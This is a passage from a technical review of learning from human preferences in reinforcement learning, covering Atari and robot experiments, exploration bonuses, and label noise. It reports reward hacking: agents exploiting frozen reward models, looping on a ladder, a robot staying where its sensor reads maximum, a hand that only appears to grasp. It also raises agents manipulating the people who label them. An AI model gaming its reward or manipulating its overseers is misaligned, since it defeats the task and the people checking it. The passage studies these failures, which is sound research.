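Comparisons helped once demonstrations had brought the agent to places where it could score. Using both beat pure imitation in eight of the nine games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Hero. The exception was Private Eye, where ordinary comparisons seriously damaged what the agent had learned from the expert. Only the automatic labels prevented this, so the high score in the table comes more from the expert than from the teacher's judgements.

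The automatic labels improved results in all three hard games. They give the reward model a clear preference even when neither clip contains any points, a case where the simulated teacher has no preference. But the reward model also learns the expert's limitations from these labels. In Breakout they made the agent worse, because the expert never sent the ball through a gap to bounce behind the wall of bricks.

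Ibarz and colleagues tried gradually removing the part of the loss that favoured the expert's actions. Performance dropped in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so the agent needed the demonstrations throughout training, not just at the start. Performance improved in Enduro, where the expert played poorly and the demonstrations had limited the agent. The dependence on demonstrations was also fragile. A small accidental mismatch between how the program blanked out the on-screen score in the recordings and in the agent's own frames reduced the agent's scores to zero in the games that relied on demonstrations most.

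Agents can also get further in these games by exploring better without human guidance. In November 2018, Uber AI Labs announced that it had solved Montezuma's Revenge with the exploration algorithm Go-Explore, though Irpan (2018) noted controversy about the result the same day. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* rewards an agent for learning progress, and the agent reached a non-trivial score within 20 million steps. Preferences can also guide exploration directly. *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2024) describes the usual approach of first learning a reward from preferences as impractical for long tasks with sparse rewards, and instead pulls the policy towards the situations visited in preferred runs.

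### Reward pits

Ibarz and colleagues thought one might expect human labels to have an advantage in the hard games, because people can recognise progress that the score ignores. To encourage exploration, the contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, although they had been told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. But their labels created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

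Suppose people prefer clips in which the figure climbs a ladder towards an unexplored part of a room. The reward model's input is only four successive frames, so it learns to reward frames that show the figure on that ladder. If climbing down isn't penalized, the agent can keep earning reward by going up and down forever, like the bicycle that circled its starting point. A person watching a 1.7-second clip can't tell how many times the agent has already climbed the ladder.

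The contractors' goals also differed from maximising the game score. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which do not lower the score, and the agent became passive, which is especially harmful in a game where it has to take risks to find anything. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart gave it an easy hit. Human labels did clearly worse than simulated ones in these three games, and about equally well in most of the other games.

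The reviewer who worried about the simulated teacher wondered whether people are bad at giving preferences, and asked whether the contractors' hours would have been better spent on more demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They didn't compare the results of having the same people spend the same hours on either demonstrations or preferences.

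### Beamrider, and Enduro again

Human labels did better than simulated ones only in Beamrider, a space-shooting game. Ibarz and colleagues think the contractors' labels probably shaped the reward there, but they didn't test this. Since Beamrider isn't one of the games chosen for being hard to explore, the result is poor evidence that human shaping solves the problem of sparse rewards.

In 2017 the clearest success for human labels had been Enduro, and in 2018 that advantage was gone. The main difference was the learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues had used A3C, which rarely discovered how to pass other cars. The following scores are for agents that learned from simulated comparisons without demonstrations:

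| Game | DQN, 6,800 labels (2018) | A3C, 5,500 labels (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 10,000 |

DQN learned Enduro well from labels based only on the score, so human shaping could add little. This supports the view that human labels had made up for A3C's poor exploration in 2017.

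Beamrider partly fits this reading, because DQN was the weaker algorithm there and human labels helped it. But DQN also lagged in Qbert, where human labels gave no advantage. Each score comes from only one or a few runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

Enduro may not be a good example of a game with sparse rewards. Ibarz and colleagues describe its points as accumulating continuously at a rate proportional to the car's speed, so two very similar clips can differ by a point. By that description, the agent has trouble reaching high scores, whereas in Montezuma's Revenge it has trouble finding any reward at all.

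### When one label in ten is wrong

Agents trained on human labels can do worse than those trained on simulated ones because people make mistakes or because they want something different from what the score rewards. To measure the effect of mistakes alone, Ibarz and colleagues made the simulated teacher give wrong answers at several rates, while keeping the demonstrations and the full 6,800 labels. They estimated the contractors' mistake rate at 5% to 10%. Errors at that level made little difference in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

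This is direct evidence that learning from comparisons can tolerate a moderate amount of random label noise, at least when the agent also has demonstrations. But the tolerance can fail in a game with a sparse reward, as it did in Montezuma's Revenge, even though the reward model still allowed for random answers as the 2017 model did.

Ibarz and colleagues don't explain why this game is so sensitive, but ties could be part of the reason. Suppose one clip in 100 contains points. Only about 135 of 6,800 pairs would then show a real preference, and nearly all the rest would be ties. If a mistaken answer to a tie means picking one of the two clips, a 5% error rate would add more than 300 false preferences. These would favour clips at random and partly cancel out, but they would outnumber the real ones by more than two to one. In a game where most pairs show a real preference, the same error rate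 would leave about 19 correct answers for every wrong one.

Random mistakes account for only part of the poor human result in Montezuma's Revenge, since the contractors' punishment of deaths was a consistent preference.

### Agents that exploit a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when the labels stop. They took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although this agent had a finished reward model from the first step, it did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward model, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

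In those three games, the agent found ways to earn predicted reward that lowered its real score, so the score collapsed during training as the predicted reward rose. The researchers trace some of these failures to the timing of the predicted reward. Reward models trained on simulated labels generally matched the game's score well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25. If a reward arrives slightly too early or too late, an agent can exploit it by repeating whatever triggers it. The frozen reward models were trained on simulated labels and came from the best runs, so neither human error nor an unlucky choice of model explains the failure.

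Continued labelling fixed most of this reward hacking. Once an agent uses an exploit regularly, it appears in the clips that the program sends for comparison. The teacher then marks it as worse, the predicted reward falls, and the agent has to find something else. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. When the reward model kept learning, they still saw temporary drops in the score while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy. The contractors labelled clips about every six hours, and an agent played roughly 1.2 million steps between sessions, so an exploit could last a while before anyone marked it down.

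*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies a similar idea to hand-written rewards. Its method keeps the written reward and learns a correction from preferences, because correcting the reward for a few transitions between states may be enough to restore good behaviour. It also directs exploration towards those transitions, whereas Ibarz and colleagues chose clips at random and had to wait for an exploit to appear.

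Continued labelling has its own risk. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* points out that when an agent maximises a reward function while still learning it from people, the agent can influence their feedback. It could then raise its reward by manipulating them.

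## Robot learning with exploration added, 2021 to 2026

In 2018, Atari agents needed recordings of expert play before human comparisons could help them in the hardest games. The equivalent for a robot is a person steering it through the whole task, which takes special equipment and some skill. From 2021 onwards, researchers looked for ways to get robots to explore with few or no demonstrations.

Robot learning systems that add exploration follow two designs. In one, human feedback defines the goal, as it did in 2017, and the program also rewards the agent for trying new behaviour. In the other, the task keeps its own reward, even if it is sparse, and feedback only influences where the agent explores. The choice matters most when people make mistakes, because a wrong answer can change what the robot finally does if feedback defines the goal, but mainly slows learning if feedback only guides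 exploration.

### Varied behaviour before the first question

To give people more varied clips to judge from the start, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, added a stage before the first question in which the agent receives no reward from people or from the task. It earns a reward only for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

$$r_{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert$$

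*s*^(*k*) is the *k*-th nearest state in the agent's memory, so the formula measures how isolated a state is. A distance of 1 from that neighbour gives a reward of log 1 = 0, and a distance of 0.1 gives −2.3. To maximise this reward, the agent must spread its visits over as many different states as it can reach. After 10,000 steps, the program starts requesting comparisons.

The rest of the method follows the 2017 loop, but uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns repeatedly from a store of past experience. Each time the reward model changes, PEBBLE relabels every stored step with its new reward, much as Ibarz and colleagues had done with DQN. Although relabelling isn't exploration, it lets the robot learn more from each human answer, because a new answer changes the reward for everything the robot has done so far.

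Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on simulated robots, mostly with a simulated teacher. On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the task reward using 1,400 labels. Their updated version of the 2017 method, Preference PPO, received up to 2,100 labels and fell short of PPO trained on the task reward. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six tasks from Meta-World, a standard collection of simulated jobs for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer, but with larger budgets, from 2,500 labels for the easier tasks to 50,000 for the hardest. Contractors in 2017 took three to five seconds per answer, and at that rate 50,000 labels would take 40 to 70 hours.

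It is hard to say how much of this came from exploration, because PEBBLE also differs from Preference PPO in its learning algorithm and how it chooses questions. The researchers separated the effects of PEBBLE's parts on only one task, in which a four-legged robot has to walk. Relabelling helped a great deal, and the exploratory stage improved results further. Adding the same stage to Preference PPO also helped on two of the three locomotion tasks. Lee and colleagues attribute the benefit to more varied clips, which lead to more useful answers. But the agent also practises moving during this stage, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two benefits.

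None of these tasks tests a sparse reward. The simulated teacher compared clips using the benchmarks' hand-written rewards, which give credit for partial progress, so two clips of a failing robot would still get different scores. The results measure how many labels a robot needs when the teacher can rank even failed attempts.

The researchers also trained some behaviours by giving feedback themselves. A simulated Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, far fewer than the 900 the 2017 team had used, although in both cases the people giving feedback had designed the algorithm. Human feedback also helped in a test where the hand-written reward was wrong rather than sparse. A two-legged robot had earned the maximum score by walking on one leg, and 200 comparisons taught it to use both.

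### A bonus for disagreement

PEBBLE's exploratory stage ends when the questions begin. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the agent exploring afterwards with a method they call RUNE. The 2017 method chose its questions by the disagreement among three reward models, and RUNE also uses that disagreement to steer the agent. The agent's reward for action *a* in state *s* at training step *t* is

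$$r_{\text{total}}=\bar r(s,a)+\beta_t\,\sigma_r(s,a),\qquad \beta_t=\beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

where r̄ is the average of the three models' predictions, σ_r is their standard deviation, and β_t is a weight that starts at 0.05 and shrinks at a rate ρ.

Suppose the models predict 0.9, 0.1 and −0.7 for one action. The average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.65, so at the start of training the action earns 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.133. A second action, for which all three models predict 0.12, earns 0.12. The agent therefore prefers the first action, and when a clip of it reaches the teacher, the teacher's answer tends to bring the models' predictions closer together. With ρ at 0.0001, the 0.05 weight halves about every 6,900 steps. After one halving, the first action earns 0.116, so the agent prefers the second.

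This is one response to the dilemma Kaufmann and colleagues describe, of choosing between behaviour that looks good and behaviour that would improve the reward model. It takes no extra human time, and PEBBLE already included the three reward models.

Liang and colleagues added the bonus to PEBBLE on six Meta-World tasks and to Preference PPO on a seventh, Button Press. The simulated teacher made no mistakes. The table gives the final success rates, first with a full budget of labels and then with half of it.

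| Task | Full budget | Full, no bonus | Full, with bonus | Half, no bonus | Half, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 10,000 | 98% | 100% | 94% | 99% |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 80% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 66% | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| Door Open | 4,000 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Door Close | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Window Close | 1,000 | 94% | 100% | 86% | 99% |
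| Button Press | 20,000 | 46% | 64% | 35% | 51% |

On all seven tasks, agents trained with the exploration bonus and half the preference labels did at least as well as agents trained with all the labels but no bonus. Across the six PEBBLE tasks, the bonus raised the average success rate from 90% to 97% with all the labels and from 82% to 95% with half.

Each figure averages only five runs, however, so some of the gains may depend on a single run. For Sweep Into with 10,000 labels, PEBBLE's success rate was 80% with a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give. The researchers also tuned the rate at which the bonus shrinks and reported the best setting, but left PEBBLE at its original settings. The consistent direction of the results across tasks is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

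Exploration bonuses that ignore human feedback and reward new or unpredictable states also made PEBBLE learn faster. RUNE was faster than three such methods on every task where the researchers compared them. So part of RUNE's benefit comes from exploring more, and part from exploring where the reward models are uncertain. This is some evidence against the claim that RLHF improves exploration, because a bonus would have helped less if learning from comparisons already led to enough exploration.

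*UBP2* (2026) extends the idea to an agent that plans ahead. The agent trains several models each of the reward, how the environment responds to actions, and the long-term value of states. It then chooses plans that combine a high predicted return with high uncertainty in all three. In most tasks, agents that planned this way succeeded earlier than agents that planned on predicted return alone or did not plan.

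### Letting people choose where to explore

A reward for novelty treats every unvisited state alike. If a robot starts in the middle of a building with nine rooms and its goal is in one of them, a novelty reward will lead it to explore all the others too. In *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) used human feedback to direct the search. They point out that a reward function both defines the best behaviour and guides the agent towards it. Their method, human-guided exploration (HuGE), uses human feedback only for the guidance.

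The program receives a goal as a state to reach, such as three blocks stacked in a certain order. It then repeats four steps:

1. People see two states that the robot has already reached and choose the one nearer the goal. They can also skip the question.
2. A network called the goal selector learns from these answers to estimate how far any state is from the goal, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
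3. The program picks a reached state that seems close to the goal, the "breadcrumb". The policy takes the robot there, and the robot then acts at random to see what lies beyond.
4. The policy trains on the resulting runs without using the human answers.

The last step depends on hindsight relabelling, which treats each run as a correct example of how to reach whatever state it reached. In the twenty-choice lock, the policy could learn how to reach the seventh light from a run that got seven choices right, even though the lock stayed shut. Every failed run becomes training data, but only about states the robot has reached, and without guidance it may never get near the goal.

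The program chooses breadcrumbs partly at random. If the estimated distance to the goal is *d*, the probability of choosing a state is proportional to *e*^(−α*d*), where α controls how much the program relies on the goal selector. For three states at distances 1, 2 and 3, setting α to 1 gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Setting it to 3 gives 95%, 5% and under 1%, and setting it to 0 makes all three equally likely. Unless α is very large, the program still occasionally chooses a state that people have wrongly judged to be far from the goal.

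This arrangement avoids the reward exploitation seen in 2018. If people's answers favoured a ladder, the robot would start too many searches from there, but it would earn no reward for climbing up and down. However, the goal has to be a state, so HuGE can learn to put a sock in a corner but not to do a graceful backflip, which depends on the movement itself.

### What guidance added

Torne and colleagues compared HuGE with other methods on six simulated tasks that random exploration was unlikely to solve. Two were mazes. In the others, a robot arm pushed a puck around walls, opened three parts of a kitchen in order, stacked three blocks, or built a small castle (a task called Bandu). A simulated teacher provided the labels. The table shows the average distance from the goal at the end of training, on a scale that differs by task.

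| Task | HuGE | Hindsight only | Comparisons as reward | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 1.45 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 29.6 | 18.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Pusher | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 11.72 | 3.43 | 7.63 | 2.84 |
| Block stacking | 0.0 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Bandu | 0.36 | 12.87 | 12.54 | 12.75 | 12.75 |

"Comparisons as reward" is the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm. It ended nearer the goal than the sparse reward did on every task, though only slightly nearer in the last two. The same approach had made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge. The difference is probably due to the teacher, which relied only on the game's score in 2018 but here used a hand-written measure of progress, with bonuses for finishing each stage.

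More surprisingly, the agent in the last column made no progress on stacking or Bandu, even though it received the teacher's measure of progress directly as a dense reward. HuGE received only comparisons based on that measure, yet came close to the goal in both tasks. Torne and colleagues say they hadn't engineered the measure to work well as a reward. A rough measure of progress may be good enough to guide where an agent searches next, even if it works poorly as a reward.

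It is less certain how much human feedback improves on a good exploration method that works without it. The researchers tested one such method, which returns to the least-visited states and explores from there, but only in Four Rooms, the easiest task, and not in the kitchen. It ended an average of 0.13 from the goal, compared with 1.6 at the starting point, so it nearly solved the task, though more slowly than HuGE.

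The researchers tested the effect of wrong answers by adding random errors to the distances that the simulated teacher compared in Four Rooms. The robot learned more slowly as noise increased, but it still reached the goal. At a noise level of 1, the goal selector's estimates had three peaks, only one of them at the goal, and the robot learned to reach all three places. An agent that maximised the same estimates as a reward could have settled on a wrong peak. If a noise level of 1 means a standard deviation of 1 on each distance, the teacher would have been wrong about 36% of the time when two states were a room apart.

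HuGE also kept working after the labels stopped. The researchers froze the goal selector while the robot was still in an early room, and the robot still reached the last room, though after a long delay. In 2018, by contrast, agents trained on frozen reward models learned to exploit them. HuGE's policy receives no reward from the goal selector, so training does not push the policy to exploit it.

This is good evidence that feedback can direct exploration and still do little harm when it is wrong. But the noise test covers one small maze, where random movement has a fair chance of making up for bad guidance. In a larger space, misdirected exploration could take too long to be practical.

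### Labels from 109 people, and a real robot

For the kitchen task, the researchers recruited 109 people in 13 countries through acquaintances. The participants gave 2,678 labels through a web page, whenever it suited them. Thirty labels took a person less than two minutes, so the labeling took under three hours of work in total. The robot learned faster from these labels than from the simulated teacher's. Torne and colleagues suggest that the human labels contained more information than the simple measure of progress used to generate the simulated ones.

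The participants' instructions listed the three things to open, in order, and included a video of a successful run. As with the four-legged Ant robot in 2017, the researchers supplied part of the definition of progress, and people applied it to pictures. The method is still useful because describing three steps to a person is easier than writing a formula that recognises them in every state. The participants' labels also worked better than 1,670 labels from four people, which suggests that combining the judgments of many untrained people did no harm, although the larger group also gave more answers.

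The researchers then trained a small wheeled robot with an arm, using only camera images. With about 130 labels, it learned to pick up socks and put them in place. The paper gives the practice time for this task as 20 hours in one place and 30 in another. The robot learned to draw the letter U in six hours with 150 labels. One person gave all the labels for each task.

Both experiments started from five imperfect demonstrations, because learning from scratch would have taken too long on a real robot. The demonstrations trained the policy and also supplied comparisons that no one had to label, since a later moment in a demonstration is usually nearer the goal than an earlier one. A 12-step drawing gives 78 such pairs. In a simulated kitchen, training on five demonstrations alone left the robot at an average distance of 11.4 from the goal, and adding HuGE reduced this to 0.9.

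### Corrections such as "more to the left"

A comparison shows which of two results is better, but not what to do differently. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) instead uses corrections to single actions, such as "more to the left". These are easier to give than demonstrations of the right action because the trainer doesn't have to know exactly how far left to go.

A network learns to predict the correction for any state and action, and the program applies these corrections repeatedly until the action stops changing. In the navigation task, each label counted as a turn of 20°, so the network could correct a heading that was 40° off in two steps. For a limited period, the agent takes the corrected actions in every other episode, and it learns from the sparse task reward throughout. Knox and Stone's most effective combination in Mountain Car had also used human feedback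 to guide the choice of actions while the agent learned from the task reward.

In a simulated billiards game, the agent received 1 point for pocketing a ball and nothing otherwise. With 500 to 1,000 labels from a program standing in for the trainer, it needed about a third fewer training steps than without guidance. In the other task, a four-legged robot received a reward only for reaching a goal 5 to 15 metres away and a penalty for collisions. Learning from this reward alone was ineffective, but 350 to 500 corrections were enough for it to start learning. Training with right-or-wrong ratings took about five times as many labels in billiards and nearly ten times as many in navigation.

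Schiavi and colleagues included a comparison that many such studies lack, in which a simple rule replaced the trainer. In billiards, aiming for the nearest ball was less useful than the trainer's corrections. In navigation, where the ordinary algorithm had failed with the sparse reward, a rule to walk towards the goal worked about as well as guidance from demonstrations, and a programmer could have written it in one line. The researchers also gave 500 corrections themselves in under 40 minutes, and a policy trained on them in simulation steered a real robot through obstacle courses.

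The timing of requests for corrections may matter less than receiving corrections at all. Muraleedharan and J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used a program to correct a simulated arm picking up a cube. The arm succeeded 61% of the time without corrections and 100% with them. Asking at random moments worked as well as asking when progress stalled, and took about the same number of corrections. However, the task was easy, and its reward already included potential-based shaping.

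### Which stage, and when

Feedback on a long task can also record how far an attempt got. A surgical robot that picks up a needle and then drops it earns the same sparse reward as one that never touches it. A person would rank the first attempt higher, but the ranking wouldn't show what the robot did well or when. *Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation* (Liuchen, Wang and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) tested feedback that includes both what the robot did well and when. The feedback came from a vision-language model, a program that takes images and text and answers in text, so the paper tested the form of feedback and not human judgement.

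For each recorded attempt, OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 received seven images and a list of the task's stages, such as approach, grasp, lift and success. It estimated the furthest stage the robot had reached and roughly when the robot first reached it, and gave a confidence level. The learning program discarded estimates with low confidence or no progress and used the rest to add extra reward around the time the robot reached the stage.

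For example, the program gave a total reward of 0.55 for reaching the lifting stage. If the robot first lifted the needle at step 40 and then dropped it, the program spread this reward over steps 30 to 50, at about 0.026 per step. Only the first lift counted, so the robot couldn't earn more by lifting the needle again. The program also replayed these moments more often and trained the policy to copy the actions that led to them. When the robot practised online, it received only the sparse reward.

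The researchers compared several kinds of feedback on five simulated tasks: picking up a block, picking up a needle, transferring a peg, inserting a tube and pulling gauze. They averaged the results over eight runs per task.

| Feedback | Average success |
|---|---|
| Sparse reward alone | 12.3% |
| One rating per attempt | 27.9% |
| Reward model trained on preferences | 35.0% |
| Match between image and task description | 44.0% |
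| The same, with more views | 52.1% |
| Stage and first arrival | 75.2% |
| Correct stages from the simulator | 88.6% |

Learning from preferences nearly tripled the success rate achieved with the sparse reward, and reporting the stage and its timing more than doubled it again. Choosing among six levels of progress can convey about 2.6 bits, versus one bit for a comparison, not counting the timing. The stage also gives an absolute measure of progress, which a comparison can't provide.

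The 40-point gap between preferences and stages overstates the effect of the form of feedback, because the methods also differed in how they learned from it. In a separate experiment with longer training, Liuchen and colleagues kept the model, images and learning program the same and changed only the kind of answer GPT-5.4 gave. Success was 76.8% with a single score and 84.2% with the stage and its time of arrival. The 7.4-point difference came largely from inserting the tube, where it was 20 points, and it averaged about 4 points on the other four tasks. The experiment didn't include preferences, so how they would do under equal conditions is unknown.

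Timing seems to matter, but the extra reward did little on its own. When the researchers tested the method on the needle task with parts removed, agents that received the extra reward without first copying recorded actions succeeded only 13% of the time. Agents that copied actions but lacked the information about timing succeeded 56% of the time, and the full method reached 87%. Much of the benefit therefore came from finding and reusing the useful parts of old attempts, which is closer to learning from demonstrations than to filling in a sparse reward.

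The reports were also far from exact. Depending on the task, GPT-5.4 named the correct stage in 33% to 58% of attempts and was at most one stage off in 73% to 91%. Its estimates of the arrival time were wrong by 8 to 25 steps on average. The method still worked despite errors of this size, although using the simulator's correct stages gave results 13 points higher. In a test on a real robot arm with a surgical instrument, the arm picked up the block in 18 of 20 attempts with stage reports, 11 with every frame scored, and 6 with the same credit spread over the whole attempt.

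The method needs someone to list the stages of each task and describe how each one looks. Someone also has to supply the attempts. In the main experiment, these came from agents trained on a dense, hand-written reward that used information from inside the simulator. Liuchen and colleagues also tested other sources with the same number of attempts. Attempts from agents trained on the sparse reward led to 73% success, compared with 85% for the original ones. Attempts from random movement never succeeded and rarely reached the late stages, and using them lowered the method's success to 34%.

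## What wrong labels do to the learned reward

The surgical robot learned from GPT-5.4's stage reports even though many of them were wrong. Whether such errors matter depends partly on where they enter the system. People who say that RLHF copes with "noise" could mean any of three problems:

- The task reward is wrong. For example, a sensor gives a robot credit for a failed grasp.
- The human label is wrong. Someone picks the worse of two clips.
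- The agent's observations include irrelevant information. A cleaning robot hears children playing while it learns where the toys go.

### Errors in the task reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyses wrong task rewards by distinguishing the true reward of a state from the reward the agent observes there. In one example, standing in the shower short-circuits a household robot's reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. A robot that maximises the observed reward will stay in the shower, and more experience there won't correct the error because the reading stays the same. Everitt and colleagues prove that if nothing is known about which rewards might be wrong, no way of choosing actions can guarantee good results.

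An ordinary agent learns the reward of a state only by visiting it, so it can't check the shower's reading against anything else. Other sources of feedback help if they report on a state from outside it. Suppose at most *q* sources are faulty and the rest report the true reward. If more than 2*q* sources report on the shower, the correct reports form a majority, so three reports are enough to overrule one faulty source. A single source is enough if the agent knows that source is reliable.

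A person comparing clips can be such a source, because the short circuit doesn't affect what the person sees. This advantage disappears if the agent's behaviour also fools the person, as it did when OpenAI's simulated hand only appeared to grasp an object.

The argument is weaker for random errors in the task reward, because an agent can average them out over many steps. A simulated robot often practises for a million steps and can receive a reward at each one, but it usually gets only hundreds or thousands of human labels, so random errors in the reward have many more chances to cancel than errors in the labels. A direct test would train one agent on comparisons and another on a task reward with random errors added. The main robot studies of label noise don't include this test, and when they train an agent on the task reward as a baseline, they use the exact reward.

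### Why random errors cancel and consistent ones don't

Suppose careful judges would prefer clip A to clip B with probability *p*, and a share ε of all labels flips at random. The share of labels that favour A is then

$$p'=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

If *p* is 90% and ε is 30%, *p'* is 66%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap between the clips shrinks from 2.20 to 0.66, but A still ranks above B. Random flips weaken every preference without reversing any, as long as ε is below one half and the same for all pairs.

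People have to give many more labels when some are wrong. A comparison can convey at most one bit of information, and random errors lower that limit to 0.53 bits at a 10% error rate, 0.12 at 30% and 0.03 at 40%. At a 30% error rate, people would need to give at least eight times as many labels to convey the same information as error-free ones.

Now suppose clip A shows an unusual way of walking, and people misjudge 70% of such pairs. The same formula gives a *p'* of 34%, so the reward model ranks B above A, and more labels only reinforce that ranking. The training procedure can't distinguish a consistent error from a preference, so the error becomes part of the learned reward. Majority votes on the lock failed for the same reason when most viewers shared a mistake.

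The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the likely damage. At a rate of 30%, errors cancel if every label has a 30% chance of being wrong, but not if the labels are always wrong for one recognisable group that makes up 30% of pairs.

### Five imperfect teachers

To measure the effects of different faults, *B-Pref* provides five simulated teachers with one fault each:

- The random teacher chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so it makes most of its mistakes on close pairs.
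- The short-sighted teacher gives each step 10% less weight than the one after it. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry 65% of the weight.
- The mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- The skipping teacher doesn't answer if even the better clip earns less than a tenth of the agent's current average for a clip of that length.
- The indifferent teacher calls two clips equal if their totals differ by less than that same amount.

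In the benchmark's tests, PEBBLE and Preference PPO often performed poorly with the random and mistaken teachers, the two that can pick the worse clip by chance. The benchmark shows the drops in performance as charts, but *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives numbers for PEBBLE with every teacher except the random one. The table shows average returns, out of 1,000, for two walking robots and success rates for two robot-arm tasks.

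| Teacher | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Indifferent | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skipping | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Mistaken, 10% | 749 | – | 93% | – |
| Mistaken, 30% | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

PEBBLE lost 13% of its return on Walker with the short-sighted teacher and 15% with the teacher that was wrong 10% of the time. When 30% of the answers were wrong, it lost about half its return on Walker and more than three-quarters of its score on the other tasks. These losses are approximate because each figure averages only five runs and the number of labels varied. Agents did much worse at a 30% error rate than at 10%, even though they received at least twice as many labels.

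Agents with the indifferent and skipping teachers did at least as well as agents with the teacher that was always right. *B-Pref* also found this on Quadruped. A likely reason is that a teacher that always picks a winner gives the same label to clips worth 30.0 and 30.1 as to clips worth 10 and 40. This pushes the reward model to separate clips that are nearly equal. Letting people call a tie or skip a question may therefore be a simple way to reduce the harm from close calls. However, the results varied widely between runs, especially on Hammer.

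*B-Pref* includes only tasks with dense rewards, because sparse rewards would add exploration problems. The benchmark therefore can't show how wrong labels and sparse rewards interact. The mislabelling test in Montezuma's Revenge is more informative about that combination.

### Softening labels

*B-Pref* also tried label smoothing, which replaces the 1 and 0 in each label with 0.95 and 0.05. The gains on Walker were marginal. Cheng and colleagues tested it at a 30% error rate and found that it made almost no difference on Walker and Quadruped.

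*B-Pref* describes label smoothing as following the 2017 method, which allowed for 10% random answers, but the two formulas have very different effects when the reward model confidently disagrees with a label. If the model scores one clip 10 higher than the other and the label prefers the lower-scoring clip, the label keeps 95% of its usual influence under label smoothing. The 2017 allowance removes nearly all of that influence because it changes the prediction instead of the label. The poor results for label smoothing therefore don't show that the 2017 allowance fails.

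### Discarding suspect labels

Cheng and colleagues designed RIME for teachers who sometimes give wrong labels. It builds on PEBBLE and uses an earlier finding that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. A label that strongly contradicts a partly trained reward model is therefore more likely than most to be wrong.

The program calculates each label's loss, which is −ln of the probability that the reward model gives to the chosen clip. It then does one of three things:

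1. If the loss is below a lower threshold, the program trains on the label as it stands.
2. If the loss is above 6.9, which means the model gave the chosen clip less than a 1 in 1,000 chance, the program reverses the label and trains on it.
3. If the loss is in between, the program leaves the label out of that update.

The lower threshold comes from a simple calculation. Suppose that no correct label has a loss above ρ. The model then gives the right answer a probability of at least *e*^(−ρ), so a wrong label must have a loss of at least

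$$-\ln\!\left(1-e^{-\rho}\right)\approx-\ln\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}$$

With ρ at 0.1, this comes to 2.35. The program has no record of which labels are correct, so it sets ρ to the largest loss among the labels it accepted in the previous update. It also adds a margin, because a correct label about unfamiliar behaviour can have a high loss. The margin starts at three standard deviations of the losses and shrinks to one.

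If the standard deviation is 0.5, the threshold falls from 3.85 to 2.85 over training. A label for a clip that the model gave a 5% chance of being preferred has a loss of about 3, so it would count early on but not later.

An untrained reward model can't identify suspect labels reliably, so RIME trains the reward model during PEBBLE's exploratory stage to predict the reward for novelty. The model then doesn't begin with random values when it starts learning from preferences. This also lets the agent keep more of what it learned in the exploratory stage. Without this warm start, the average return on Walker with 30% of labels wrong fell from 741 to 457.

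The next table compares RIME at that error rate with PEBBLE and with a simpler filter that drops up to 30% of the labels, highest loss first.

| Task | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with simple filter | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 431 | 572 | 741 |
| Quadruped | 125 | 295 | 301 |
| Button Press | 22% | 74% | 80% |
| Hammer | 9% | 38% | 59% |

RIME did best on all four tasks, although the simple filter came close on two. The filter had an advantage because its 30% limit matched the true error rate, which developers wouldn't normally know. RIME's benefit also depends on the task. On Cheetah, a simulated running robot, it did only as well as PEBBLE on average across all the error rates Cheng and colleagues tried.

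Filtering doesn't remove the need for more labels. On Button Press, with 30% of the labels wrong, RIME's success rate rose from 39% with 10,000 labels to 80% with 20,000.

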